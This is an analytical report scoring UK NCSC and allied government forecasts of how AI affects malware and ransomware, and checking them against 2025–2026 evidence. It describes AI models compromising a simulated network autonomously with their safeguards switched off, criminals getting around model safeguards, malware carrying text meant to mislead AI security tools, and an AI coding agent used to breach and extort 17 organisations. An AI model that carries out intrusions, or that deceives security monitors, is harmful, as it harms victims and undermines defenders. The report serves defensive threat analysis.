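# Government forecasts of AI's effect on malware and ransomware: the UK's NCSC and its counterparts

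## What the NCSC forecast in 2024 and 2025, and how to read it

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises government, companies and the public on cyber attacks. Its assessment team's forecasts, like other British intelligence assessments, consist of short judgements, most with a stated probability. The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. A third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, followed in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028.

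The team draws on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. McFadden (2025), the minister who launched the 2025 assessment, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*. Outsiders therefore see the conclusions but very little of the evidence. Neither public text cites a case or a count of incidents, so readers can judge the forecasts only by comparing them with what happened afterwards.

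### From first access to extortion

Malware is software written to harm a system, spy on it or take control of it. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. In September 2023 the NCSC and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which pursues serious and organised crime, published *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*. It describes a ransomware supply chain in which different criminals often do different jobs and sell their work to one another.

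To gain access, criminals scan the internet for devices with known flaws, try common passwords, or send phishing emails that trick people into opening an attachment or following a link. Phishing also spreads "stealers", which harvest passwords, and "loaders", which report on a machine and then install further malware. Initial access brokers buy access to victims' systems in bulk, test it, work out what each victim is worth and resell the best access for thousands of dollars. The buyer, typically an affiliate of a ransomware group, spreads through the network, often with tools made for system administrators or legitimate security testers, and then runs the ransomware. The group that wrote the ransomware rents it out "as a service", usually with one website for negotiating and another for leaking the data of victims who refuse to pay. Some criminals now steal data and extort victims without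 locking their files. Victims who pay do so in cryptocurrency, which the criminals split and pass through several exchanges to hide the trail. The stages of an intrusion, from researching the target to taking the data, are called the attack chain.

Ransomware code is easy to get. According to the NCSC and NCA, writing it is not technically challenging, a seller listed the source code of one strain, Dharma, for as little as $2,000, and the leaked code of two others, LockBit 3.0 and Conti, is free to anyone. Most access is opportunistic, and most incidents result from unpatched devices, weak passwords or missing second login checks. An AI system that could write ransomware would thus remove only a small obstacle. AI could matter more if it helped attackers get in or pick victims worth the effort, and the NCSC's 2024 argument about ransomware is based on those stages.

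### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express likelihood in words with fixed numerical meanings. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale, which analysts call the probability yardstick.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
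| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The scale predates the AI forecasts. Defence Intelligence (2023), an arm of the Ministry of Defence, said that the British intelligence community already used a seven-range yardstick, with deliberate gaps between the ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The UK government prefers words to figures such as "55%" for much the same reason, since most of these judgements do not rest on quantitative data.

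Some of the terms are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" is below 50%, so the analyst thinks the event is slightly more likely not to happen. Events called "unlikely" happen more often than the word suggests, and about three in ten should occur if the analyst has judged them well.

Experiments suggest that readers do not absorb such scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people to read statements from American intelligence reports and say what range of probabilities the writers had meant. The answers overlapped with the official American ranges by 32% on average when readers saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions made little difference. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this measure too harsh,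 because it penalised people for giving a narrower range within the official one. On their own measure, agreement rose to 51% for words alone, 60% with the link and 82% with brackets. Agreement was lowest for "unlikely" in both analyses. The American ranges differ from the British ones, so the percentages do not apply exactly, but the NCSC's layout (a chart near the top, then words without numbers) resembles the formats that readers understood less well.

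Probability is also separate from confidence, which describes how sound the evidence behind a judgement is. Under UK government guidance, analysts can rate confidence as high, moderate or low. Neither of the NCSC's two assessments includes such a rating, so readers cannot tell whether a "highly likely" rests on plentiful intelligence or thin reporting.

### Turning a judgement into a checkable claim

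*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) gives two conditions for scoring a forecast. The event must be clear enough to settle whether it occurred, and the certainty must be a number. Most real forecasts meet neither condition. The yardstick provides the number, and writing out the event, actor, date and probability for every judgement can meet the other condition.

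In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC said that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The deadline is the end of 2024, and "unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%. The NCSC had named the actors in the previous sentence as those with good training data, expertise and money. But it never defines an "advanced" use, so two people could agree on every fact about 2024 and still score the forecast differently.

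*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked more than 1,500 forecasts that one assessment unit had produced over about six years. It found high calibration (events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time) and high discrimination (the analysts gave higher probabilities to events that went on to happen). The NCSC's two short documents on a single trend contain far too few independent judgements for that kind of test, so their claims have to be weighed one at a time. If something "almost certain" fails to happen, that is serious evidence against the forecaster, and much stronger evidence than if something "unlikely" happens.

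### January 2024: more attacks, and uneven gains

The NCSC's headline judgement was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks over the two years to January 2026. The NCSC added that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree, and that the threat up to 2025 would come from better versions of existing techniques.

This is a causal claim, which makes it harder to check than it looks. Attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a boom in cryptocurrency or the collapse of a police operation. They can also fall while AI is helping attackers, if defences improve faster. The NCSC wrote that defenders' use of AI would offset the effect by an amount it could not yet estimate. A rise in incidents is therefore consistent with the forecast but does not confirm it, although the NCSC proposed a similar measure as an indicator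 of AI use.

The NCSC's table is more informative. It estimates AI's "uplift", the gain in capability over what an attacker could do without AI, for three groups of attackers and five parts of the attack chain.

| Attacker | Reconnaissance (researching a target) | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Exfiltration (taking data out) |
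|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Novices: less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

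The NCSC's scale runs from minimal uplift to moderate uplift, then "uplift" with no adjective, then significant uplift, so "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift". One cell in the table, on the tools of highly capable states, gives a probability, while the others give the size of the uplift.

The biggest gain in the table is for novices in social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. Generative AI can write fluent messages and lure documents without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give phishing away. Experienced gangs gain less because they could already produce a convincing email, or pay someone who could. The gains in exfiltration come from AI's ability to summarise large amounts of data quickly, which helps an intruder find the files worth stealing.

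### The argument from phishing to ransomware

The NCSC judged that criminals, including ransomware groups, were already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding, and would almost certainly continue. Phishing provides some of the initial access that ransomware needs, by delivering malware or stealing passwords. AI makes attacks easier for novices, who can then break into more accounts and devices. The NCSC concluded that this improved access would "likely contribute to the global ransomware threat" over the next two years. On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of 55–75%.

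A novice with a stolen password still has to spread through the victim's network, the one stage where the table shows novices gaining nothing. Novices could still contribute to ransomware by selling their access to a broker, who sells it to someone with the skills to use it. But more access for sale would not necessarily mean more ransomware. The NCSC and NCA had noted the year before that few victims pay, and that stolen credentials and vulnerable devices were already readily available. If criminals already had access to more networks than they could exploit, better phishing would add little, which is a fair reason for the NCSC to go no further than "likely".

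The NCSC worded its press release less carefully than the assessment. It announced that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks "including ransomware", which raises the probability for ransomware from 55–75% to 95% or more. It also wrote that the enhanced access "will contribute" to the threat, without the word "likely". Someone who read only the release would see a much firmer forecast than the analysts had made, and could fairly call it wrong on evidence that would not contradict the assessment. Lindy Cameron, the chief executive at the time, was more restrained and called AI's emerging use in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

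Even the careful version of the claim would be true if AI "contributed to the threat" only slightly, without raising the number of attacks. Only a stronger version is worth testing, namely that AI-assisted access led to a noticeable number of ransomware attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

The NCSC also based the whole 2024 assessment on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period. It defined this as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Stating the assumption was good practice, but the NCSC set no threshold for a significant breakthrough, so a defender of the forecast could excuse a wrong prediction by saying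 that one had occurred.

### Who gains in malware? Two answers in one document

The text and the table of the NCSC's 2024 assessment disagree about malware. In the text, the NCSC wrote that AI was likely to help with malware and exploit development by making existing techniques more efficient, but that the work would still need human expertise. Any limited uplift would therefore "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". But in the table, novices get moderate uplift in tools, while organised crime groups, which are already capable, get only minimal uplift.

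The difference in starting points does not fully reconcile them. A novice who could write nothing gains a good deal by producing something crude, whereas a professional saves a few hours, and the words "from low base" suggest this reading. But it explains only why the novice's gain might be larger, and according to the text the novice should have no gain.

A better reading is that the text describes who can develop malware with AI's help, while the table describes who ends up with better tools. The NCSC also wrote that organised groups would spread AI-enabled tools to novices, and that it was almost certain capable groups would sell such tools to anyone willing to pay. This reading fits most of the document, but nothing in the table's heading or key supports it. The minimal uplift for organised crime also still looks odd, since the text describes only capable actors as benefiting.

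Press coverage followed the NCSC's text. The TechRepublic article *National Cyber Security Centre Study* (Crouse, 2024) reported that phishing and malware attackers could use AI but that "only sophisticated ones are likely to have it".

The difference matters for scoring. Suppose that a person with little skill uses a chatbot in 2025 to build working malware. The NCSC was wrong according to the text but right according to the table. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose one version before looking at the cases, because otherwise either outcome could be counted as a success. The text is the better choice because it gives a probability (80–90%). A novice who develops working malware with AI, and could not have done so without it, would count against that forecast, but a novice who buys a finished tool would not.

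The NCSC said AI could generate malware that evades detection, but only if it was trained on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility (40–50%) that highly capable states held enough malware to train such a model. Outsiders have no practical way to check what malware a foreign intelligence service holds.

### May 2025: basic malware, faster exploitation and a limit on automation

Sixteen months later the NCSC said attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation", reconnaissance, research into software flaws, social engineering and processing stolen data. It judged it highly likely (80–90%) that this would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". In the same document it said attackers would almost certainly exploit an "additional threat vector", the AI systems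 that organisations are connecting to their own networks. The two statements are compatible if the first is about attackers' use of AI and the second is about victims' use of it, and only the first concerns malware and ransomware.

In 2024 the NCSC classed AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws as a limited uplift, but in 2025 it expected the most significant development in AI and cyber attacks to come from this area. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further, putting anyone slow to install updates at greater risk. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed as they were.

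In 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards of existing AI models and commercial security-testing tools, and would offer the results "as a service". In January 2024 it had already reported NCA analysis suggesting that criminals had begun to offer generative AI as a service. The 2025 assessment added the method of misusing other people's models, whereas the earlier one had focused on training data. The NCSC also expected these services to help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruptive operations, again from a low base.

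The forecast's most quoted limit is that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to remain in the loop. But the NCSC thought it almost certain that those people would keep experimenting with automating parts of the attack chain, including rapid changes to malware to escape detection. "Unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, which is still substantial. To meet the description, an attack must be advanced and cover every stage with no human directing it. The NCSC does not define "advanced", and the word "development" leaves open whether a laboratory demonstration would count. The sensible test for a forecast about threats is an attack on a real victim.

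The deadline is also imprecise. In *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, the compliance company ISMS.online paraphrased the judgement as "unlikely before 2027", which would end the forecast period at the close of 2026. "To 2027" could equally include all of 2027. The best guide to what the NCSC meant is the press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, which uses the phrase "the next two years" and so puts the deadline in May 2027.

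The 2025 assessment does not use the word "ransomware". Its general remarks about criminals and the volume of intrusions cover ransomware, but it gives no separate probability for it, so only the January 2024 assessment contains a ransomware forecast. The NCSC also warned that "Technical surprise is likely". Taken literally, that means a 55–75% chance of something the analysts had not foreseen. The warning is honest and almost impossible to get wrong, since somebody will always be surprised in a field moving this fast. It should slightly lower a reader's trust in the other judgements, but it does not excuse an error in any of them.

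### Six claims to test

The 2024 assessment uses several time limits: two years, eighteen months, "to 2025" and "the near term". Its subtitle refers to the next two years, so 24 January 2026, which has passed, is a reasonable deadline where the NCSC gave no other. The 2025 forecasts run until May 2027, though two of them could be settled earlier if a novel kind of attack or a fully automated one appears.

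| Claim | Event | Actor | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks | All attackers | January 2026 | Almost certain, 95% or more |
| 2 (2024) | Access gained with AI's help adds to ransomware | Cyber criminals, including novices | January 2026 | Likely, 55–75% |
| 3 (2024) | AI's help in developing malware benefits only those already capable | All attackers | January 2026 | Highly likely, 80–90% |
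| 4 (2025) | AI adds to intrusions by improving existing techniques, without creating novel ones | All attackers | May 2027 | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| 5 (2025) | Criminals get around AI safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service | Skilled cyber criminals | May 2027 | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| 6 (2025) | AI carries out every stage of an advanced attack with no person directing it | Any attacker | May 2027 | Unlikely, 25–35% |

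## What other governments said, and how the NCSC revised its forecast in 2026

The NCSC issued its 2024 and 2025 forecasts alone. On 22 June 2026 it joined agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) in publishing *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page warning and appeal to company leaders. Its signatories head the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the NCSCs of the UK and New Zealand, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the US National Security Agency's cyber security directorate.

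The agencies expected frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Nobody can score this forecast as written, because the agencies gave no probability and described no event that would show the transformation had happened. Three months later, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the nature of the transformation remained unclear.

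The agencies also made a weaker claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's summary for Australia, contains this weaker version. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) followed on 24 June with a statement urging Canadian organisations to strengthen their defences before an incident became a major crisis.

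### Where the five governments agree with the NCSC

The joint statement covers much less ground than the NCSC's own forecasts. It never uses the words "ransomware" or "malware", so it does not address whether AI will increase ransomware or write effective new malware. The agencies also did not assess how close fully automated attacks might be.

The June statement says AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. Lower barriers help newcomers most, which fits the NCSC's 2024 table better than its text, which limited any uplift in malware development to attackers who were already capable. The two documents don't directly contradict each other, because barriers could fall for phishing but not for malware. But someone who read only the June statement would expect more from novices than the NCSC's analysts did in 2024.

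The agencies agree with the NCSC's 2025 forecast about the speed of exploitation. They wrote that AI was already shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, though they gave no measurements. They were reporting what they had seen, both here and in their remark that adversaries already use AI to move faster, and the document's only real forecast is the one about months.

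Their advice fits the modest version of that forecast, in which AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks, better than the dramatic one, in which AI fundamentally transforms them. They told leaders to disconnect systems that need not be online, install updates faster, replace unsupported technology, control who can log in and rehearse for incidents, and they conceded that "these actions are not new". Such defences would still work against faster versions of familiar attacks, although organisations would have less time to put them in place. It would be surprising if they were enough against fundamentally different attacks.

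Worry about frontier AI and cyber attacks extended beyond the alliance. Martin reported similar concerns from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, and from China's top intelligence official.

### Old technology: from "likely" to "highly likely"

The NCSC made a more precise forecast in the same month. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave the annual security lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC assessed that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology (old equipment and software, often no longer updated by its maker) at scale across critical national infrastructure. This infrastructure includes the systems a country depends on, such as power,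 water, health and finance.

On 8 July the government gave Parliament the NCSC's view of attacks of this kind. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the probability in that answer as "highly likely". On the yardstick, the forecast had moved from "likely" (55–75%) to "highly likely" (80–90%) in about three weeks. The NCSC may have raised its estimate, but it is at least as plausible that someone describing a speech used "likely" in its everyday sense, which the yardstick is meant to prevent.

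Either figure is higher than the "realistic possibility" that the NCSC gave in May 2025 to critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027. The 2026 forecast has a longer deadline, which accounts for some of the increase. But it also predicts exploitation at scale, which is worse than greater vulnerability, and an analyst who had not changed their mind would have given it a lower probability.

### Chismon's case that AI favours attackers

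Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in a blog post on 21 September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Martin sets out the reasoning, which starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

An attacker's AI system gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or fails, and malware either contacts the attacker or doesn't. Automated tools do well when they can try something, see whether it succeeded and try again. Defenders often lack such a signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

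Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack usually has little consequence for the attacker, but a defender works on live systems that the organisation needs. A bad update can cut off remote access for all the staff, and a badly chosen firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concluded that a person must consider every defensive step and take responsibility for it. He wrote that a failed fix that knocks out the company's systems would look much like a successful hack to some board members, although they can't complain to an attacker.

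He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result, and automated defences to struggle to keep up. He advised starting with low-risk tasks, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts, and judging anything more ambitious by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He thought that making autonomous defence safe enough to use was an unsolved problem.

The argument is strong for responding to an attack in progress but weaker for finding flaws. A defender who searches their own software for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker, and can test a copy without disrupting the live system. Events in 2026 support this. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel,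 the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The British government's trial, Project DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential security issues in live government systems. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Chismon's asymmetry also applies after somebody has found the flaw. Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look, and each organisation must still install it without breaking systems it depends on. If AI produces fixes faster than organisations can install them, the backlog grows and attackers can exploit the flaws that remain. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security at Surrey University quoted by EconoTimes, worried instead about access to the tools. He said that if defenders cannot get the best AI systems, "the bad guys will beat them to it".

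Six weeks after Chismon's post, the NCSC wrote in its Annual Review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". According to Martin, the reasoning is that defenders own the environment, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what behaviour is acceptable in it. The NCSC added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on direction and investment. The two positions are compatible if Chismon was describing the present and the Review was describing an advantage that defenders have yet to realise. To help realise it, the government is spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. But the NCSC gave no probability for its prediction, and because it made the advantage conditional on investment, a bad outcome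 could always be blamed on too little investment.

### The November 2026 forecast

The NCSC published its Annual Review on 3 November 2026, the same month as its third AI assessment. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, quoted the review's main judgements about AI. The NCSC thought it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would "routinely use AI cyber" for geopolitical ends. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would act as a force multiplier. That term implies a capable person whose efforts AI multiplies, which is similar to the 2025 judgement that skilled people would have to stay in the loop.

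| Subject | May 2025, looking to 2027 | 2026, looking to 2028 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | No separate forecast | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure: highly likely |
| Critical infrastructure | More vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag: realistic possibility | AI used against known flaws in its old technology: "likely" in June, "highly likely" in July |
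| Scale of attacks | More frequent and intense: almost certain. Greater volume and impact: highly likely | Greater speed, scale and efficiency: highly likely. Unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months": a "real prospect" |
| New techniques | Improves existing techniques without creating novel ones: highly likely | AI has not "invented new ways to attack us": no probability |

The ransomware forecast is the NCSC's first since January 2024, when it judged that AI-assisted access would likely contribute to the global ransomware threat. The NCSC now uses "highly likely" instead of "likely", but a single attack would fulfil the new forecast, whereas the 2024 one concerned ransomware as a whole.

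An event can be very likely to happen at least once even if it is rare. Suppose that ransomware gangs attack ten British infrastructure operators before the deadline, and that each attack independently has a 15% chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. So the NCSC could have reached "highly likely" while expecting most ransomware attacks to involve no such malware. The forecast also does not cover whether the total number of attacks will rise.

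Whether the forecast comes true also depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. The term could cover malware that was written with an AI model's help but runs without one, or only malware that queries a model while it runs. The broad reading makes the forecast easy to fulfil, since the NCSC had said in 2024 that criminals, including ransomware groups, were already using AI to write code. On the narrow reading, malware of a much less common design would have to reach a British hospital or power company. EconoTimes's account of the Review lists choosing targets, identifying weaknesses in networks and developing malicious code among the tasks that AI could speed up. That list favours the broad reading, though the word "powered" suggests the narrow one.

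The broad reading is also harder to check. Malware that calls a model contains traces of the connection, but finished code may not show who or what wrote it. Investigators might need a gang's chat logs or a confession to find out, so the forecast could come true without anyone outside the gang knowing.

The deadline is as vague as the one in 2025. EconoTimes took "by 2028" to mean before 2028 begins, which leaves fourteen months. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, uses "within two years", which points to November 2028, the better date to use. That headline also describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure", but omits "highly likely" and any mention of ransomware. The NCSC made a similar mistake in its January 2024 press release. The headline on Constantin's article understates the forecast by using "likely" instead of "highly likely".

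Horne's warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents is even harder to score. The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "we face a real prospect" of such a rise "in the coming months". "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, and although it sounds like "realistic possibility", most listeners would probably take it to mean something stronger. He attributed the danger to flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. This explanation agrees with the NCSC's 2025 view that AI improves existing techniques, but it fits poorly with the "fundamental" transformation in the statement that Horne signed in June.

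The NCSC's wording on the overall threat became slightly less certain in 2026, but this should not count as a revision, because summaries on its website are evidently a poor source of calibrated probabilities. In January 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase attacks. In May 2025 it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense threats. In the summary of *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the Annual Review, it called AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. It would be odd for the NCSC to have grown less sure of this after two more years of evidence. In the same summary it called AI "unlikely" to change those actors' goals fundamentally, which on the yardstick would leave a substantial chance that it does, and the NCSC can hardly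 have meant that.

### December 2026: the Zero Energy test

The newest evidence, on automation, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

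AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run without human help, using paths the designers had not put there. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

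For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes the exact times less reliable, but it is unlikely to fully explain why one model always succeeded and another never did.

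The NCSC responded with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose summary describes a changed "risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the NCSC's message that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The progress from a weakly defended network in April to a hardened one by December is also the best support so far for the Five Eyes agencies' timeline of "months".

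In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027, because skilled people would have to stay in the loop. Zero Energy undercuts much of that reasoning by showing that a model can now compromise a fairly well secured network alone, for less than an hour of a specialist's time costs. It does not disprove the forecast, because the network was simulated. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did reach real systems during security evaluations, but Martin reported that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, which hardly counts as advanced.

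The main obstacles to turning the laboratory result into a criminal attack are now getting access to a capable model without its safeguards and getting past defenders. The NCSC's case for a structural advantage depends on defenders who watch their networks and change them when something looks wrong. Zero Energy gives no information about the effect of defenders, because there were none in the test.

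## Checking the forecasts against the AI malware found in 2025

In 2025, security companies and AI developers reported cases in which AI wrote malware, ran inside it or helped someone carry out an intrusion. These cases vary widely as evidence about the NCSC's forecasts. A malware sample, which is a file that researchers have obtained, may come from a criminal, a spy or a student. Finding one does not show that anyone used it on a victim.

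Some malware is written by AI but needs no model once it is finished. Other malware queries a large language model (LLM), an AI system that can write prose and program code, while running on the victim's machine, and then acts on the replies. Malware that queries a model isn't necessarily more dangerous, because it stops working if it loses its connection to the model, and the replies may be wrong.

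The forecasts are mostly about uplift, so it also matters what the attacker could have done without AI. If a few lines of ordinary code would have done the same job, the model added little to the attacker's abilities.

### PromptLock, LameHug and PromptFlux

The security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Someone had uploaded Windows and Linux versions to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to write short scripts that searched a victim's files, copied some of them out and encrypted them. ESET had not seen it in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

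The ransomware turned out to be a university experiment. ESET learned this two days after announcing its discovery, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET then added a note that the university's prototype closely resembled its samples, but still described them as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested the prototype on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller, each with ten sensitive files. The model had to find those files, decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, write the code and compose a ransom note. The two open models they tried found 63% and 69% of the sensitive files on average, but only 38% and 48% of those on the controller, probably because its important files were configuration settings and did not look private. The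 stealing routine worked in 65% of runs, the encrypting routine in 85% and the destroying routine in 95%. The smaller model got the specified encryption right in only one of eight cases, while the larger one always got it right but often refused to open private files. A full run would have cost about $0.70 at commercial prices.

The researchers assumed that the attacker was already on the machine. Their prototype had no way to spread through a network, gain higher privileges or remain on a system. Criminals could already get ransomware code cheaply or for free, so PromptLock mostly automated a task that had never been much of an obstacle for them. Its ability to sort files by value is more interesting, because ordinary scripts do that badly and the NCSC had predicted in 2024 that AI would help attackers find the data worth stealing.

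LameHug, unlike PromptLock, was used against real targets. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails to government bodies that impersonated ministry officials and carried the malware in an attachment. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state service that CERT-UA belongs to, the program gathered information about the computer, looked for documents in three common folders and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

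The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reported that this was the first malware Google had seen querying an LLM in live operations. The program sent fixed requests to an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and ran the commands it returned without checking them. The model added little, because the tasks never changed and the malware's developers could have written the commands themselves. Doing so would also have spared them from relying on an outside service, for which they had probably stolen the access tokens. One plausible benefit of using the model is that the file contained no suspicious commands for a scanner to recognise. Google does not give the number of victims.

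Google found PromptFlux in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it queries Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code that antivirus programs might not recognise. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. However, the developer had disabled the function that would update the program, and Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google then shut down the accounts and other assets connected to it. The file names suggested a financial motive, but Google did not identify the developer.

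Google nonetheless announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", though its list of five malware families is weak support for that claim. The list includes PromptLock, which ESET had connected to a university two months earlier, and PromptFlux, which did not work. A third, FruitShell, contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools but does not use a model to attack anything. That leaves LameHug and QuietVault. QuietVault steals developers' access tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

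### A ransomware seller, an extortionist and a spy campaign

The cases more relevant to the forecasts are those in which AI helped the attacker and any malware was conventional. Most of the detail about these cases comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and can read the logs of accounts it suspects of misuse.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a person in the UK who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. The ransomware encrypted files, deleted backup copies and included several methods for avoiding security software. It cost $400 on its own or $800 as a full kit with a control panel, and a tool for disguising programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasion methods, or fixed faults, without Claude. The report does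 not mention any buyers or victims.

The same report covers a criminal who used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen data. It then analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. Instead of encrypting the data, the criminal threatened to publish it and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

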